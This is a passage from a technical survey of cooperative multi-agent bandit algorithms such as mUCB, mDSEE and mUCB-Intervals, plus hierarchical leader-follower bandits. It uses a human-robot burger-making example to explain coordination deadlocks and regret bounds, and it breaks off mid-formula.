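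Deadlocks can also form very early. Suppose the agents make each burger once instead of five times and break ties in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). After those four burgers, there is an 8.6% chance that the person favours (0,0) and the robot (1,1), and a 2.9% chance of the reverse. So in about 12% of runs, the team is already stuck with one of the two worst burgers. These runs alone add 0.086 × 0.4 + 0.029 × 0.6, or about 0.05 lost successes per round, to the average regret, which makes the regret of naive UCB linear. Over 100,000 rounds, they add about 5,200 lost successes, while the UCB1 guarantee for a single controller limits the loss to about 850.

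### Why identical observations solve the problem

If both agents see every success, naive UCB can work. Bıyık and colleagues note that the team then reduces to a single agent choosing among the joint actions, with logarithmic regret.

The agents' records never diverge, so the team makes the same choices as a single controller running UCB. Both agents start with empty records, so they compute the same indices and choose the same burger. Each plays its own part, and the team makes the burger that both intended. Both then record the same result, so their records still match in the next round.

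The agents can agree even with imperfect sensors, as long as they register the same successes. If both relied on one camera that missed half the smiles, they would learn more slowly but would still agree. They also don't need to see each other's choices. Chang and colleagues show that agents with the same rewards can work out what their partners did, because each can compute everyone's next action.

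Both agents need to use the same index formula. If the robot used a much larger exploration constant than the person, it could favour a burger the team had rarely made while the person favoured the burger with the best average result. The team could then deadlock even though both agents had seen the same results.

The agents also need a common rule for breaking ties. Suppose each burger has been made once, and only patty with tomato and cheese with lettuce succeeded. Both agents then give these two burgers the same index. If the person takes the first on the list and the robot takes the last, they make patty with lettuce. The tie remains, so they do the same in every later round. Chang and colleagues prevent this by ordering the joint actions in advance, so that both agents choose the same one. Independent coin flips would also end this tie, since the agents would pick the same burger half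 the time and its index would then change.

### Independent rewards and Theorem 4

Agents who see each other's choices can still fail when their rewards are not identical, even though each knows which joint choice produced each of its rewards. In Theorem 4, Chang and colleagues construct a team bandit in which each agent receives its own independent reward and their algorithm, mUCB, has linear regret. mUCB is naive UCB with a fixed opening sequence and a shared rule for ties. The theorem is stated for agents who see neither each other's choices nor each other's rewards, but its proof lets them see the choices.

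The counterexample has two players with two arms each, numbered 1 and 2. The reward for each pair of arms is uniformly distributed within 0.05 of that pair's mean. The players first try every pair once. With positive probability, player 1 then has the highest average for (2,1) and player 2 has the highest average for (1,2). The paper joins these two conditions with "or", but the argument needs both. Each player then plays its own arm from the pair it ranks highest. This is arm 2 for both players, so the team plays (2,2), which has a mean reward 0.6 below that of the best pair.

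The proof then considers how the index of (2,2) might compare with the indices of the players' favourites after the next reward. In every case, both players choose arm 2 again, for the reason that kept the burger team at patty with lettuce. If B is the event that the players begin with these two favourites, the regret satisfies

R(T) ≥ P(B) · (T − 4) · 0.6.

P(B) does not depend on T, so this lower bound grows in proportion to T. Independent rewards create the initial disagreement, but the linear regret follows from the claim that every index except that of (2,2) stays the same. If other indices could change, the players might return to their favourites and discover that one is better.

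For example, suppose (2,1) and (1,2) both have a mean of 0.8. Each player is equally likely to prefer either one after a single draw, so P(B) is 1/4 and the team loses at least 0.15 per round on average. If the means are 0.80 and 0.76, P(B) is still about 0.15. P(B) falls to zero only when the means are at least 0.1 apart, because the ranges of possible rewards then no longer overlap.

Larger gaps offer no such protection when rewards are successes or failures, which vary much more, because an agent can still see one success from a poor burger and one failure from a good one. The argument therefore applies to every matrix of independent success-or-failure rewards with at least two rows and two columns, provided the success rates are strictly between zero and one and not all equal. A longer warm-up makes the disagreement less likely but does not rule it out. After 25 copies of each burger,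 the partners in the earlier example ranked the two best burgers in opposite orders about 8% of the time. If they then switched to naive UCB, those teams would be stuck, and the average loss would be about 0.04 per round.

The proof has a gap as written. mUCB sets δ to 1/t² in round t, so while a cell goes unplayed, its bonus grows slowly and its index changes. The conclusion still holds because the team has played each of the three cells other than (2,2) exactly once. Their bonuses therefore stay equal, and the order of their indices never changes. The same reasoning applies to the 12% of burger teams that get stuck after four rounds.

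When the counts differ, a growing bonus can end a deadlock because the index of a less-played cell rises faster, but this may take a very long time. Suppose an agent's favourite cell has been played 40 times and another cell 20 times, and the favourite's average is 0.25 higher. With the UCB1 bonus, √(2 ln t / n), the other cell overtakes the favourite after about 1,500 rounds. With a difference of 0.5, it would take more than four trillion rounds.

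Theorem 4 applies to only one algorithm, since the method in *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* achieves logarithmic regret under the same conditions. An algorithm very close to naive UCB can also work well on a different kind of task. Chang and Lu study teams in which every agent sees a list of features for each joint action at the start of a round. The expected reward of every joint action depends on its features through the same unknown weights, so each result improves an agent's estimates for all cells, including those the team did not play. The features also change from round to round, and if they come from a suitable random distribution, two cells rarely have almost equal expected rewards. As their estimates improve, the agents disagree less often, and regret grows only as √T up to a logarithmic factor.

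This protection disappears if an adversary chooses the features. Chang and Lu give an example in which two diagonally opposite cells always have nearly equal rewards and the other two give no reward. The agents may then disagree with constant probability in every round, which again makes regret linear.

### Recognising the failure in logged data

The clearest sign of a deadlock is a long run of the same joint action when neither agent intended it. A list of the team's actions doesn't show what each agent wanted, so a robot should also log, in every round, the joint action to which it gives the highest index. A person's favourite is harder to know, but an experimenter can ask. In the burger study, participants complained more often that the naive robot insisted on poor burgers.

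The same failure appears in the counts. In the example above, the count for patty with lettuce rises by one each round, while the counts for patty with tomato and cheese with lettuce stay at five. In a team that is learning properly, one joint action also dominates eventually, but both agents favour it. If both favour cheese with lettuce and keep making it, the team has settled on an inferior burger. Its regret is also linear, but better coordination would not help because the agents already agree.

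In a deadlock, regret plotted against the number of rounds is a straight line. On the logarithmic time axis that Chang and colleagues use, linear regret curves upward and logarithmic regret is the straight line. Calculating regret requires the true success rates, which are known in a simulation but not in a real shop. In a shop, each agent can instead compare its recent rewards with its average for its favourite. In the example, the person's favourite averages 0.8 but recent burgers succeed at a rate of 0.4, and the robot's favourite averages 0.4 but it registers recent successes at a rate of 0.2, so each agent's recent rate is half its favourite's average.

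Averages over many runs can hide how severe a deadlock is. If 12% of simulated teams get stuck after four rounds, they add about 0.05 per round to the average regret, which looks like a small inefficiency shared by all teams. Plotting the runs separately shows that the stuck teams lose 0.4 or 0.6 successes every round.

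## Rules agreed before play begins

A designer who programs every agent can prevent deadlocks, even if the agents cannot exchange messages during play, by giving them all the same rules for exploring, breaking ties and discarding poor options. The rules that work depend on what the agents see. mUCB requires a common reward, mUCB-Intervals requires agents to see each other's choices, and mDSEE requires neither.

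Suppose the burger shop replaces the person with a second robot. The row robot places the patty or the cheese, and the column robot places the tomato or the lettuce.

### mUCB: identical records and an agreed tie-break

In mUCB, by Chang and colleagues, the robots first make every burger once in a fixed order. The row robot plays 0, 0, 1, 1 while the column robot plays 0, 1, 0, 1, so each knows which burger produced which result. From then on, both compute the index

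(average reward) + √(4 ln t / n)

for every burger, where t is the round and n is the number of times they have made that burger. Each robot plays its part of the burger with the highest index. If two burgers tie, both robots take the one that comes first in the agreed order.

For example, suppose (0,0) and (1,1) succeed in the opening and the other two burgers fail. The two successful burgers tie for the highest index, and both robots play 0 because (0,0) comes first. The row robot cannot see the tomato, but it knows that its partner has made the same calculation, so it credits the fifth result to (0,0). If that burger fails, (1,1) has the highest index and both robots play 1 in the sixth round.

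Chang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

3 Σ Δ + (6 + 4√2) ln T · Σ 1/Δ,

where both sums run over the inferior joint actions. The gaps in the burger matrix are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, and their reciprocals add up to 9.17. The bound is therefore about 107 ln T + 3.6, or 988 lost successes in 10,000 rounds. The bound is higher than the 73 ln T + 5 of UCB1 because the theorem also covers rewards that vary more than successes and failures can, and mUCB uses a larger bonus to allow for them. One detail matters for implementation. The proof computes the bonus from the total number of rounds T, while the algorithm as listed uses the current round t.

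The same paper gives a second bound, of order √(T log T), that does not depend on the gaps. It also shows that regret stays logarithmic if each burger's rewards follow a Markov chain, where each result influences the next.

*Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithms for Bernoulli Rewards* (Nguyen, Parada and Chang, 2026) replaces the bonus with one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence when each reward is either a success or a failure. The resulting algorithm, mKL-UCB, attains the Lai–Robbins constant, so its regret on the burger matrix approaches 3.68 ln T. The improvement is smaller in short runs. At 10,000 rounds, the bound with its lower-order terms is still about 530 lost successes, roughly half of mUCB's.

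### What one missed success can do

mUCB depends on both robots recording the same result every time. Suppose the column robot's sensor fails once, in the first round, and records the success of (0,0) as a failure. The other results are the same as before. After the opening, the row robot aims for (0,0) and plays 0, but the column robot now ranks (1,1) highest and plays 1. The team makes patty with lettuce, (0,1). Neither robot sees the other's choice, so the row robot credits the result to (0,0) and the column robot credits it to (1,1).

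This burger fails with probability 0.6. If it does, the row robot next aims for (1,1) and the column robot for (0,0), and the team makes cheese with tomato, the worst burger. Again, each robot credits the result to a burger that the team did not make.

If both robots later favour (1,1), they can get stuck there. When one robot tries (0,0) while the other stays with (1,1), they produce one of the two worst burgers. The first robot attributes the poor result to (0,0), which then looks even worse. *DCM Bandits* (2026), which extends mUCB to users who click on several items in a list, calls this kind of error miscoordination.

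Private randomness causes the same problem even without a sensor fault. Nguyen and colleagues point out that mUCB fails if the agents break ties at random or use Thompson sampling with different random seeds, because an agent cannot work out what its partner did. Randomness is harmless only if it does not affect the shared records. In *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026), agents choose from a continuous range, such as grilling times. They divide the range into bins and follow a shared timetable, but each may pick any point within its scheduled bin because the agents record results only by bin.

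### mDSEE: a timetable for exploring

If the robots cannot see each other's choices and also receive different rewards, neither can work out what the other will do. They can still agree on when to explore. In phase λ of mDSEE, also by Chang and colleagues, the robots make every burger K(λ) times in a fixed order. Each robot then plays its part of the burger with the highest average in its own records until the round number reaches the next power of two, when phase λ + 1 begins. The averages should include only results from exploration, because a robot knows what its partner played only during exploration.

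Chang and colleagues used K(λ) = λ in their simulations. For the burger matrix, this gives the following timetable:

| Phase | Exploration rounds | Robots keep to their favourites until round | Results per burger so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 33–48 | 64 | 10 |
| 7 | 257–284 | 512 | 28 |
| 12 | 8,193–8,240 | 16,384 | 78 |

The robots explore for only 312 of the 10,000 rounds, which loses them about 94 successes. They also lose successes when they commit to different burgers. After phase 7, they rank the two best burgers in opposite orders in roughly 8% of runs, and then spend the next 228 rounds making one of the two worst. After phase 12, this happens in only about 0.5% of runs. The expected loss from wrong commitments is about 100 successes, using a normal approximation, which brings the total loss to roughly 200.

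The regret bound for mDSEE is of order K(⌊log₂ T⌋) · log T. With K(λ) = λ, the order is log² T. A slower-growing K brings the bound closer to log T, but K cannot stay constant unless the designer knows the gaps. Each period of commitment is about twice as long as the last, so the chance of a wrong choice must fall by more than half each time. For success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, halving that chance takes about 14 new results per burger. A smaller gap requires more results, but a K that grows without limit eventually provides enough for any gap.

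mDSEE also needs a unique best joint action, as *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* points out. Suppose cheese with lettuce succeeded at a rate of 0.8, like patty with tomato. Each robot would be about equally likely to prefer either one, however much data it had. The robots would commit to different burgers about half the time and then lose 0.4 or 0.6 successes per round, so their regret would grow linearly. A tie between two burgers in the same row would do no harm, because the row robot would make the same choice for both. For a long time, a near tie is as bad as an exact one. If the two best rates were 0.80 and 0.79, 78 results per burger would hardly help the robots agree.

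### mUCB-Intervals: a veto by deviation

If the robots can see each other's choices, they can use them as signals. Chang and Lu introduced mUCB-Intervals for this case in 2023. The robots keep a shared list of candidate burgers and make them in turn. For each burger, each robot also keeps an interval around its own average,

(average reward) ± γ √(2 ln T / n),

where the designer chooses γ. Before making its part of the next burger, a robot checks whether that burger's interval lies entirely below the interval of another burger. If so, the robot deliberately plays a different action. Both robots see that the finished burger is not the scheduled one and strike the scheduled burger from their lists.

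Suppose the robots make two copies of each burger and watch different customers, as in the earlier example of independent rewards. They plan for 10,000 rounds and use γ = 1/√2, so each interval extends √(9.21/n) on either side of the average. According to Hoeffding's inequality, such an interval misses the true rate with probability at most 2/T². The agreed order is (1,0), (1,1), (0,0), (0,1). After 100 rounds of each burger, the intervals extend 0.303 on either side:

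| Burger | Row robot's average | Row robot's interval | Column robot's average | Column robot's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) cheese, tomato | 0.19 | −0.113 to **0.493** | 0.21 | −0.093 to 0.513 |
| (1,1) cheese, lettuce | 0.62 | 0.317 to 0.923 | 0.59 | 0.287 to 0.893 |
| (0,0) patty, tomato | 0.80 | **0.497** to 1.103 | 0.78 | 0.477 to 1.083 |
| (0,1) patty, lettuce | 0.41 | 0.107 to 0.713 | 0.38 | 0.077 to 0.683 |

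Cheese with tomato comes next. In the row robot's records, the interval for cheese with tomato ends at 0.493, just below the start of the interval for patty with tomato. In the column robot's records, the two intervals still overlap. The row robot therefore places the patty instead of the cheese, while the column robot places the tomato as scheduled, so the team makes patty with tomato. Both robots notice the change and remove cheese with tomato from the list. Cheese with lettuce is next.

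This veto wasted no round because it happened to produce the best burger. In general, a veto wastes one round, and the robots need only one veto for each burger they strike. If both veto in the same round, they still waste only one round.

If every average equals the true rate, the robots strike cheese with tomato after making it 103 times, patty with lettuce after 231, and cheese with lettuce after 922. By then they have played about 2,180 rounds and lost about 340 successes, and afterward they make only patty with tomato. An exact tie between two best burgers would also do no harm, since both would usually stay on the list and the robots would alternate between them.

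### How reliable the veto is

The 2023 paper proves that regret grows as log T, with each inferior joint action contributing in proportion to 1/Δ, and gives a bound of order √(T log T) that does not depend on the gaps. It states these results for every γ > 0, but the proof takes the chance that an interval fails to be δ^γ, while the inequality it cites gives δ^(γ²/2), so the proof does not cover small γ. With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, one success for one burger and one failure for another separate their intervals. If patty with tomato came first on the list, about 30% of teams would eliminate it in the fifth round and never make it again. The paper warns that a very small γ can eliminate good arms.

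Feng and colleagues have since given a cleaner proof for a slightly different version. Their agents ignore the reward from a veto round and wait until the end of a cycle to shorten the list, which keeps the counts equal. The proof also requires the intervals to be wide enough that failures become rare.

The 2023 paper compared mUCB-Intervals with mDSEE over 100,000 rounds, in ten runs with normally distributed rewards and γ = 0.5. mUCB-Intervals had clearly lower regret than mDSEE, and its advantage grew with the number of joint actions. It also had lower regret than mUCB. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the designs, because mDSEE does not require agents to see their partners' choices, and the width of the intervals also affects regret. In the burger example, mDSEE loses about 200 successes in 10,000 rounds, while mUCB-Intervals loses about 340 with γ = 1/√2 and about 170 with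 γ = 0.5.

Intervals based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence are narrower at the same level of confidence. In the burger example, they reduce the number of rounds needed to reject cheese with lettuce from 922 to about 760. The reduction is greater when successes are rare. With success rates of 0.05 and 0.15 and 100,000 rounds of play, the number needed falls from about 4,600 to 1,600. Nguyen and colleagues, who propose these intervals, claim that the leading term of the regret is twice the Lai–Robbins bound. This does not follow from their theorem, because reaching that constant requires shrinking the tolerances, which makes another term grow without limit.

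A robot that misreads its partner's action can also mistake it for a veto. Xu, Nguyen and Chang (2026) note in *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification* that one such error can wrongly eliminate a joint action. In the burger shop, the error can spread to the rest of the list. Suppose the robots make patty with tomato as scheduled, but the column robot mistakes the patty for cheese and strikes the burger from its list, while the row robot keeps it. When the row robot next schedules patty with tomato, the column robot has moved on to patty with lettuce. They make patty with lettuce, which the row robot takes for a veto, so it too strikes patty with tomato. The robots' schedules are now one step apart, and they keep mistaking each other's choices for vetoes. Seven rounds after the original error, only cheese with lettuce is left on both lists.

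Xu, Nguyen and Chang suggest repeating the signal to guard against misreadings. If the agents repeat each veto for three rounds, they can tolerate one misreading, and with five rounds they can tolerate two. This adds little to the regret because vetoes are rare.

Their paper also compares the three conditions on a different task, naming the best few joint actions. With a common reward, the team does as well as a single controller even though choices are hidden. With private rewards, visible choices let the agents coordinate, but the bound on the chance of error is larger by a factor equal to the number of agents, because any of their separate records could be misleading. With private rewards and hidden choices, the paper's method needs four times as many samples to reach the same confidence.

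### Vetoes when agents silently miss successes

The proofs for mUCB-Intervals assume that all agents' rewards have the same mean. This assumption does not hold in the main burger model, where one robot may record every success and the other only half. None of these papers analyses mUCB-Intervals under silent misses, but the following informal argument suggests it should still work.

Silent misses shrink all of a robot's averages by the same factor, so they preserve the ranking. If one burger's interval lies entirely below another's, the first burger almost certainly has a lower success rate. Each robot's vetoes are therefore as reliable as they would be without silent misses, even though its averages are too low.

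The robot that sees better will usually veto first. With perfect observation, it needs 922 rounds of the cheese and lettuce burger to reject it. A robot that misses half the successes needs four times as many, about 3,700, but it can follow its partner's veto. The regret should therefore depend on the higher of the two observation probabilities, and the robots need not know in advance who sees better. Both robots can watch the same customer because the argument does not need their records to be independent.

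With mDSEE, the robot that sees less limits the team, because each robot has to pick the right burger on its own. After 78 results per burger, a robot that misses half the successes ranks cheese with lettuce above patty with tomato about 9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a robot that sees everything.

The argument fails if a robot's miss rate depends on the burger. The smile camera described earlier records averages of 0.40 for patty with tomato, the better burger, and 0.54 for cheese with lettuce. The robot would veto patty with tomato after about 1,900 rounds of each. A partner that sees every success would usually prevent this by rejecting cheese with lettuce first, but one that misses half the successes of every burger would be too slow, and the team would permanently lose its best burger.

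### Changing situations and extreme rewards

In 2025, Chang and Lu extended the approach to the contextual tasks from the previous section, where features predict the reward of each joint action. The agents estimate the weights that connect features to rewards rather than eliminating joint actions, because the best joint action can change every round. If they receive the same reward, each can use LinUCB, a standard one-agent algorithm, with an agreed rule for breaking ties. The regret bound then grows as √T up to a logarithmic factor and does not depend on the number of joint actions.

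If the agents receive different rewards, Chang and Lu strengthen the term that pulls the estimated weights towards zero. This keeps the agents' uncertainty small enough for their choices to agree in most rounds, as long as the features are suitably random. If the agents do not see each other's choices either, they all play one fixed joint action for the first √T rounds, which is enough to estimate the weights because that action's features keep changing. They then stop updating their estimates and act on them.

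The bounds for both cases again grow as √T up to a logarithmic factor, but they also contain the factor mK^(2m) for m agents with K actions each. Even for two agents with two actions each, the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 29,000, ignoring constants. This exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound is little use for a run of that length. Chang and Lu also simulated runs of 10,000 rounds with two to four agents, repeating each setting five times. Agents with the same reward tended to do best. Agents that stopped updating their estimates kept losing reward at a constant rate because they never corrected their remaining errors.

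In August 2026, Feng and colleagues extended all three methods to rewards with extreme values. They assume that the average of |X − μ|^(1+ε) is at most v, with ε between 0 and 1, and that the agents know both v and ε. If ε is less than 1, the variance can be infinite. When the agents share rewards or see each other's choices, an inferior joint action adds regret proportional to log T / Δ^(1/ε). At ε = 0.5, halving the gap Δ quadruples this regret, while for ordinary rewards it would double it. If neither condition holds, a version of mDSEE has regret of order log² T.

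Feng and colleagues tested all three methods with two agents, two actions each and average rewards of 0.44, 0.57, 0.91 and 0.25. Over a million rounds, the average regret in ten runs was 214 for the version of mUCB, 292 for the version of mDSEE and 4,115 for the version of mUCB-Intervals. This reverses the ranking of the 2023 experiment. Agents using mUCB-Intervals can reject an option only when two intervals separate completely, which takes eight times as many samples at ε = 0.5 as comparing two indices. This method added no regret after about 70,000 rounds, so they expect it to overtake the others in longer runs. It is doubtful that it would overtake the version of mUCB, because agents that plan for a longer run also need wider intervals and lose more reward before they finish eliminating options.

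### Why a person is unlikely to follow these rules

With mUCB, the robot has to predict exactly what its partner will do next. A human partner would need to remember every result, compute four indices, each with a logarithm and a square root, and break ties in the agreed order. Forgetting one result would have the same effect as the sensor fault described above.

With mUCB-Intervals, a person would have to keep making cheese with tomato for about 103 rounds. After 20 rounds, most people would have seen it fail about 16 times and want to stop. If they switched to another burger whenever they felt like it, the robot would count each switch as a veto. It would also count accidents as vetoes, so if a person picked up the wrong ingredient by accident once in a thousand rounds, the team would mistakenly rule out patty with tomato in about 42% of runs.

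A person may also misunderstand the robot. Bıyık and colleagues note that people coordinate by watching others' actions and reasoning about them. Someone who sees the robot place lettuce instead of tomato could reasonably conclude that it prefers lettuce, when it only meant to reject the burger with tomato.

mDSEE demands the least of a person, because a screen could show which ingredient to place during exploration. The person would then only have to choose a favourite and keep to it until the next phase. But people often change their minds after a few failures, and a robot that cannot see the bottom layer would not notice. The robot would keep playing its part of a burger that the person was no longer making.

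## When one agent sees the other's choice first

The rules in the previous section work only if every agent follows the same plan. When agents take turns, they can demand much less of a partner. Suppose the robot puts a patty or cheese on the bun and passes it to a person, who sees the robot's choice and adds tomato or lettuce. The person then closes the burger, so the robot never sees the topping. Both later learn whether the customer was satisfied.

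Kao, Wei and Subramanian call this arrangement a hierarchical bandit in *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure*. The first mover has A actions and the second has B. The second mover has the easier task because it sees its partner's choice, so it faces A ordinary bandits with B arms each, one for each action the first mover can take. In Bıyık and colleagues' setting, the agents move simultaneously, so the follower has to guess its partner's choice from recent ones.

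### How a learning partner misleads the first mover

If a burger with a patty fails, the robot cannot tell whether the patty was a bad choice or the person added the wrong topping. Early on, a wrong topping is the likely explanation. A person who chooses toppings at random satisfies 60% of customers with patties, while one who has learned to add tomato satisfies 80%.

This does no harm in the burger matrix, because cheese is affected equally and patties look better throughout. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the ranking changes. Depending on the partner's response, the first mover's average reward is 0.6 or 0.2 after its first action, and 0.5 or 0.4 after its second. While the partner tries both responses equally often, the two actions average 0.4 and 0.45, so a first mover that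 stops exploring then commits to the second action. Once the partner has learned the better responses, the actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5, and the first mover loses 0.1 in every later round. The two agents have different rewards in this example, but the mistake depends only on the first mover's rewards, so a team can make it too.

One remedy is for the first mover to wait until its partner has finished exploring and discard everything it observed before then. Some of Donahue and colleagues' algorithms do this, which gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Agents that share a reward can achieve lower regret without a waiting period.

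### The enlarged bonus

Kao and colleagues let the second mover run any algorithm with a suitable regret guarantee, as long as it keeps a separate copy for each first move. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following must hold at all times. After the first mover has chosen an action n times, the second mover's total loss from imperfect responses to that action is at most

√(κ B n ln(T/δ)),

where κ is a constant that depends on the algorithm. UCB1 and KL-UCB both qualify.

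The first mover keeps one average for each of its own actions and plays the action with the highest index,

(average reward) + c √(ln(T/δ) / n) + √(κ B ln(T/δ) / n),

where c is another constant. The first bonus allows for bad luck, as in ordinary UCB. The second is the partner's guarantee divided by n, which limits how much the partner's mistakes can have lowered the average. Together they make the index at least as high as the action's value with a fully trained partner.

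The ordinary bonus shrinks too fast because the second mover must divide its n rounds among B responses. With only about n/B results for each, it cannot reliably distinguish responses whose success rates differ by less than about √(B/n). It may therefore still be losing that much per round when the ordinary bonus has fallen to about √(1/n). The enlarged bonus is about √B times the ordinary one, which keeps the first mover trying each action long enough for its partner to learn.

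### An example with four toppings

Suppose the person can choose from four toppings. Patties succeed at a rate of 0.8 with tomato and 0.2 with any other topping, while cheese succeeds at a rate of 0.6 with all four. For each base, the person tries the toppings in turn and drops the poor ones with the interval test from mUCB-Intervals. In a run of 10,000 rounds, with the same interval half-width of √(9.21/n), dropping the poor toppings for patties takes 103 patties with each topping. Those 412 patties succeed at an average rate of only 0.35.

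If the robot uses the ordinary bonus, √(9.21/n), it never makes that many. After 117 patties, the index for patties is 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.63, below the 0.8 that patties could achieve. The index for cheese also approaches 0.63 by the end of the run, so the robot makes hardly any more patties. By then the person has tried each topping on only about 29 patties, too few to drop any. Planning for a longer run does not help, because the person needs about 44 ln T patties and the robot makes only about 16 ln T.

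To enlarge the bonus, the robot needs a limit on how many successes the person loses by choosing poor toppings. With high probability, the person drops any topping whose success rate is more than four interval half-widths below the best, so using one poor topping on m burgers loses at most about 4√(9.21m) successes. If four toppings share n burgers equally, together they lose at most 4 × 4√(9.21n/4) = 8√(9.21n) successes. Dividing by n and adding the ordinary bonus gives an enlarged bonus of 9√(9.21/n), or 27.3/√n.

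| | Ordinary bonus | Enlarged bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Size after n burgers with one base | 3.03/√n | 27.3/√n |
| Index after 117 patties | 0.63 | 2.87 |
| Patties made in 10,000 rounds | about 117 | about 7,000 |
| Successes lost | about 2,030 | about 780 |

These figures assume that the averages match the true rates. With the enlarged bonus, the person has made 412 patties by about round 1,030 and adds only tomato after that. The robot still makes about 3,000 burgers with cheese, because the guarantee allows for a loss of 493 successes over the first 412 patties, while the person loses only 185. A tighter guarantee would let the robot settle sooner.

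### Why regret stays low

Kao and colleagues prove that regret is of order √(ABT ln(T/δ)) with high probability. Let v be the value of a first move followed by the best response, and let v* be the highest such value.

1. The index of every first move is at least its v, so the index of the best one is at least v*.
2. The first mover plays the action with the highest index, so that index is also at least v*.
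3. No response is better than the best one, so an action's average can exceed its v only through luck. The gap v* − v for the chosen action is therefore at most about the size of its bonus, which is of order √(B ln(T/δ)/n).
4. The sum of 1/√n over N pulls is at most 2√N, so an action played N times contributes a loss of order √(BN ln(T/δ)). Over all A actions, this is largest when each is played T/A times, and the total is then of order √(ABT ln(T/δ)).
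5. The second mover's own losses add up to the same order, by its guarantee.

A single controller with AB joint actions has a worst-case regret of order √(ABT), so hiding the second mover's choice costs little.

For logarithmic regret, the second mover's guarantee must also be logarithmic. Its loss after each first move must be at most κ ln(T/δ) times the sum of 1/gap over the inferior responses, where a response's gap is measured from the best response to the same first move. UCB1 satisfies this too. The first mover then plays an inferior action only about B ln(T/δ)/(v* − v)² times, and the team's regret is of order

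ln(T/δ) × [Σ B/(v* − v) + Σ 1/gap].

The first sum covers the inferior first moves, and the second covers the inferior responses to the best first move. Leaving out constants, the bracket equals 2/0.2 + 1/0.4 = 12.5 in the original burger matrix, compared with 9.17 for a single controller. The best first move does not have to be unique.

Kao and colleagues note that their proof also works if each agent receives its own independent reward with the same mean. Such rewards can cause a permanent deadlock under mUCB, but here the second mover responds to its partner's actual choice.

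They do not analyse silent misses, but a simple adjustment should work if each agent's miss rate is constant. If the person registers each success with probability p, the guarantee limits the loss in registered successes, so the limit on lost satisfied customers is 1/p times as large. A robot that sees every success should multiply the second bonus by 1/p. If the robot also misses successes, its averages are lower and the person's mistakes reduce them by less, so the same bonus is still large enough.

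### Whether a person could meet the guarantee

The person can learn in any way, including from experience in another kitchen, as long as the losses stay within the limit. They don't have to calculate an index, follow a timetable or know how the robot chooses.

The guarantee can fail if the person gives up on a topping too soon. Suppose someone tries tomato and lettuce once on each base and then sticks with whichever did better. On patties, there is an 8% chance that tomato fails and lettuce succeeds, and this person would then add lettuce to every later patty. The robot would see patties succeed at a rate of 0.4. If the person had learned to add lettuce to cheese, the robot would switch to cheese, which succeeds at a rate of 0.6 with lettuce. The team would then lose 0.2 per round, instead of the 0.4 it would lose by staying with patties.

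Occasional slips may do little damage, though they also break the guarantee eventually, because losses at a constant rate outgrow √n. If the person adds the wrong topping 5% of the time, patties succeed at a rate of 0.78 and cheese at 0.58. The robot still learns to choose patties, and the team loses only 0.02 per round.

Choosing κ is harder. For an algorithm, κ comes from a proof, but for people a designer would have to estimate it, for instance by measuring how many successes volunteers lose on their first n burgers with each base. If κ is too high, the robot wastes rounds on poor bases, and if it is too low, the robot can abandon a good one.

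An expert who always adds the right topping meets the guarantee with no losses, and the robot then faces an ordinary bandit with A arms. But expertise can also hide information, as *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows for tasks with a continuous range of actions. It describes a self-driving car whose human partner always swerves in time, so aggressive manoeuvres look as harmless to the car as safe ones. When the reward is a linear function of d features, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^((d−4)/(d−2)). With twelve features, this is T^0.8, while a learner that controlled both choices would achieve about √T. In other tasks, the robot can learn by watching the expert. For example, it can learn where a load should go if the person always carries the load to the right destination from wherever the robot drops it.

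If the person moves first, the robot can meet the guarantee by running UCB1, but the person then has to be unusually patient. Donahue and colleagues give the example of a user choosing how to phrase requests to a chatbot that is learning how to respond. A user who drops a good phrasing after a few poor answers makes the same mistake as the robot with the ordinary bonus. People may therefore find it easier to move second, as when a recommender system offers a selection and the user picks from it.

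In both examples, the agents may also want different things. Donahue and colleagues prove that an enlarged bonus still gives regret of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, if the agents agree on which outcomes are nearly equal and which are far apart. If they don't agree on this, at least one of them can have linear regret compared with what it would get if both knew the rewards and responded optimally.

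### More agents and longer tasks

Kao and colleagues extend the method to several second movers who all respond to the same first move. For example, a supplier might choose one base for three kitchens. Each kitchen adds its own topping and sees only its own customers' reactions, while the supplier sees only average satisfaction. The regret in average reward is still of order √(ABT ln(T/δ)), where B is now the average number of responses per kitchen. Adding kitchens does not increase this bound, because they all learn at the same time. The result requires that no kitchen's choice affects another's reward.

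In a deeper hierarchy, D agents choose one after another, and each sees all the choices before its own. If every agent has A actions, the regret is of order √(A^D · D · T ln(AT/δ)). Each agent's bonus has to account for the learning of every agent after it, so the earliest agents need the largest bonuses. The constants in the proof are also large, with a factor of 2 in the last agent's bonus, 20 in the one before it, and 128 in the one before that. With three agents, two actions each, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the first agent would have to play an action about a million times before its bonus fell below 1, the highest possible reward. A designer would need much smaller constants, which the proof does not cover.

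If each joint action also changes the state of the task, as when a team builds a burger layer by layer, the second mover's results depend on what the first mover will do in later steps, so a guarantee from the second mover is no longer enough. Kao and colleagues therefore specify both agents' algorithms. The second mover computes the best joint plan and plays its own part, even if the first mover departs from that plan. For T episodes of H steps with S states, regret is of order √(H⁷S²ABT), up to logarithmic factors, while the known lower bound is √(H²SABT). With four steps and ten states, the two differ by a factor of about 100.

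Östman, Gattami and Gillblad (2023), in *Decentralized Online Bandit Optimization on Directed Graphs with Regret Bounds*, consider agents that see only some of the earlier choices. An arrow in a directed graph shows who sees whom, and the graph contains no loops. Each agent runs a separate copy of a one-agent algorithm for every combination of choices it can see. The algorithm they use is designed for rewards that may change over time. For two agents, they state a regret bound of

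4√(ABT) + 4√(AT) + A + 1,

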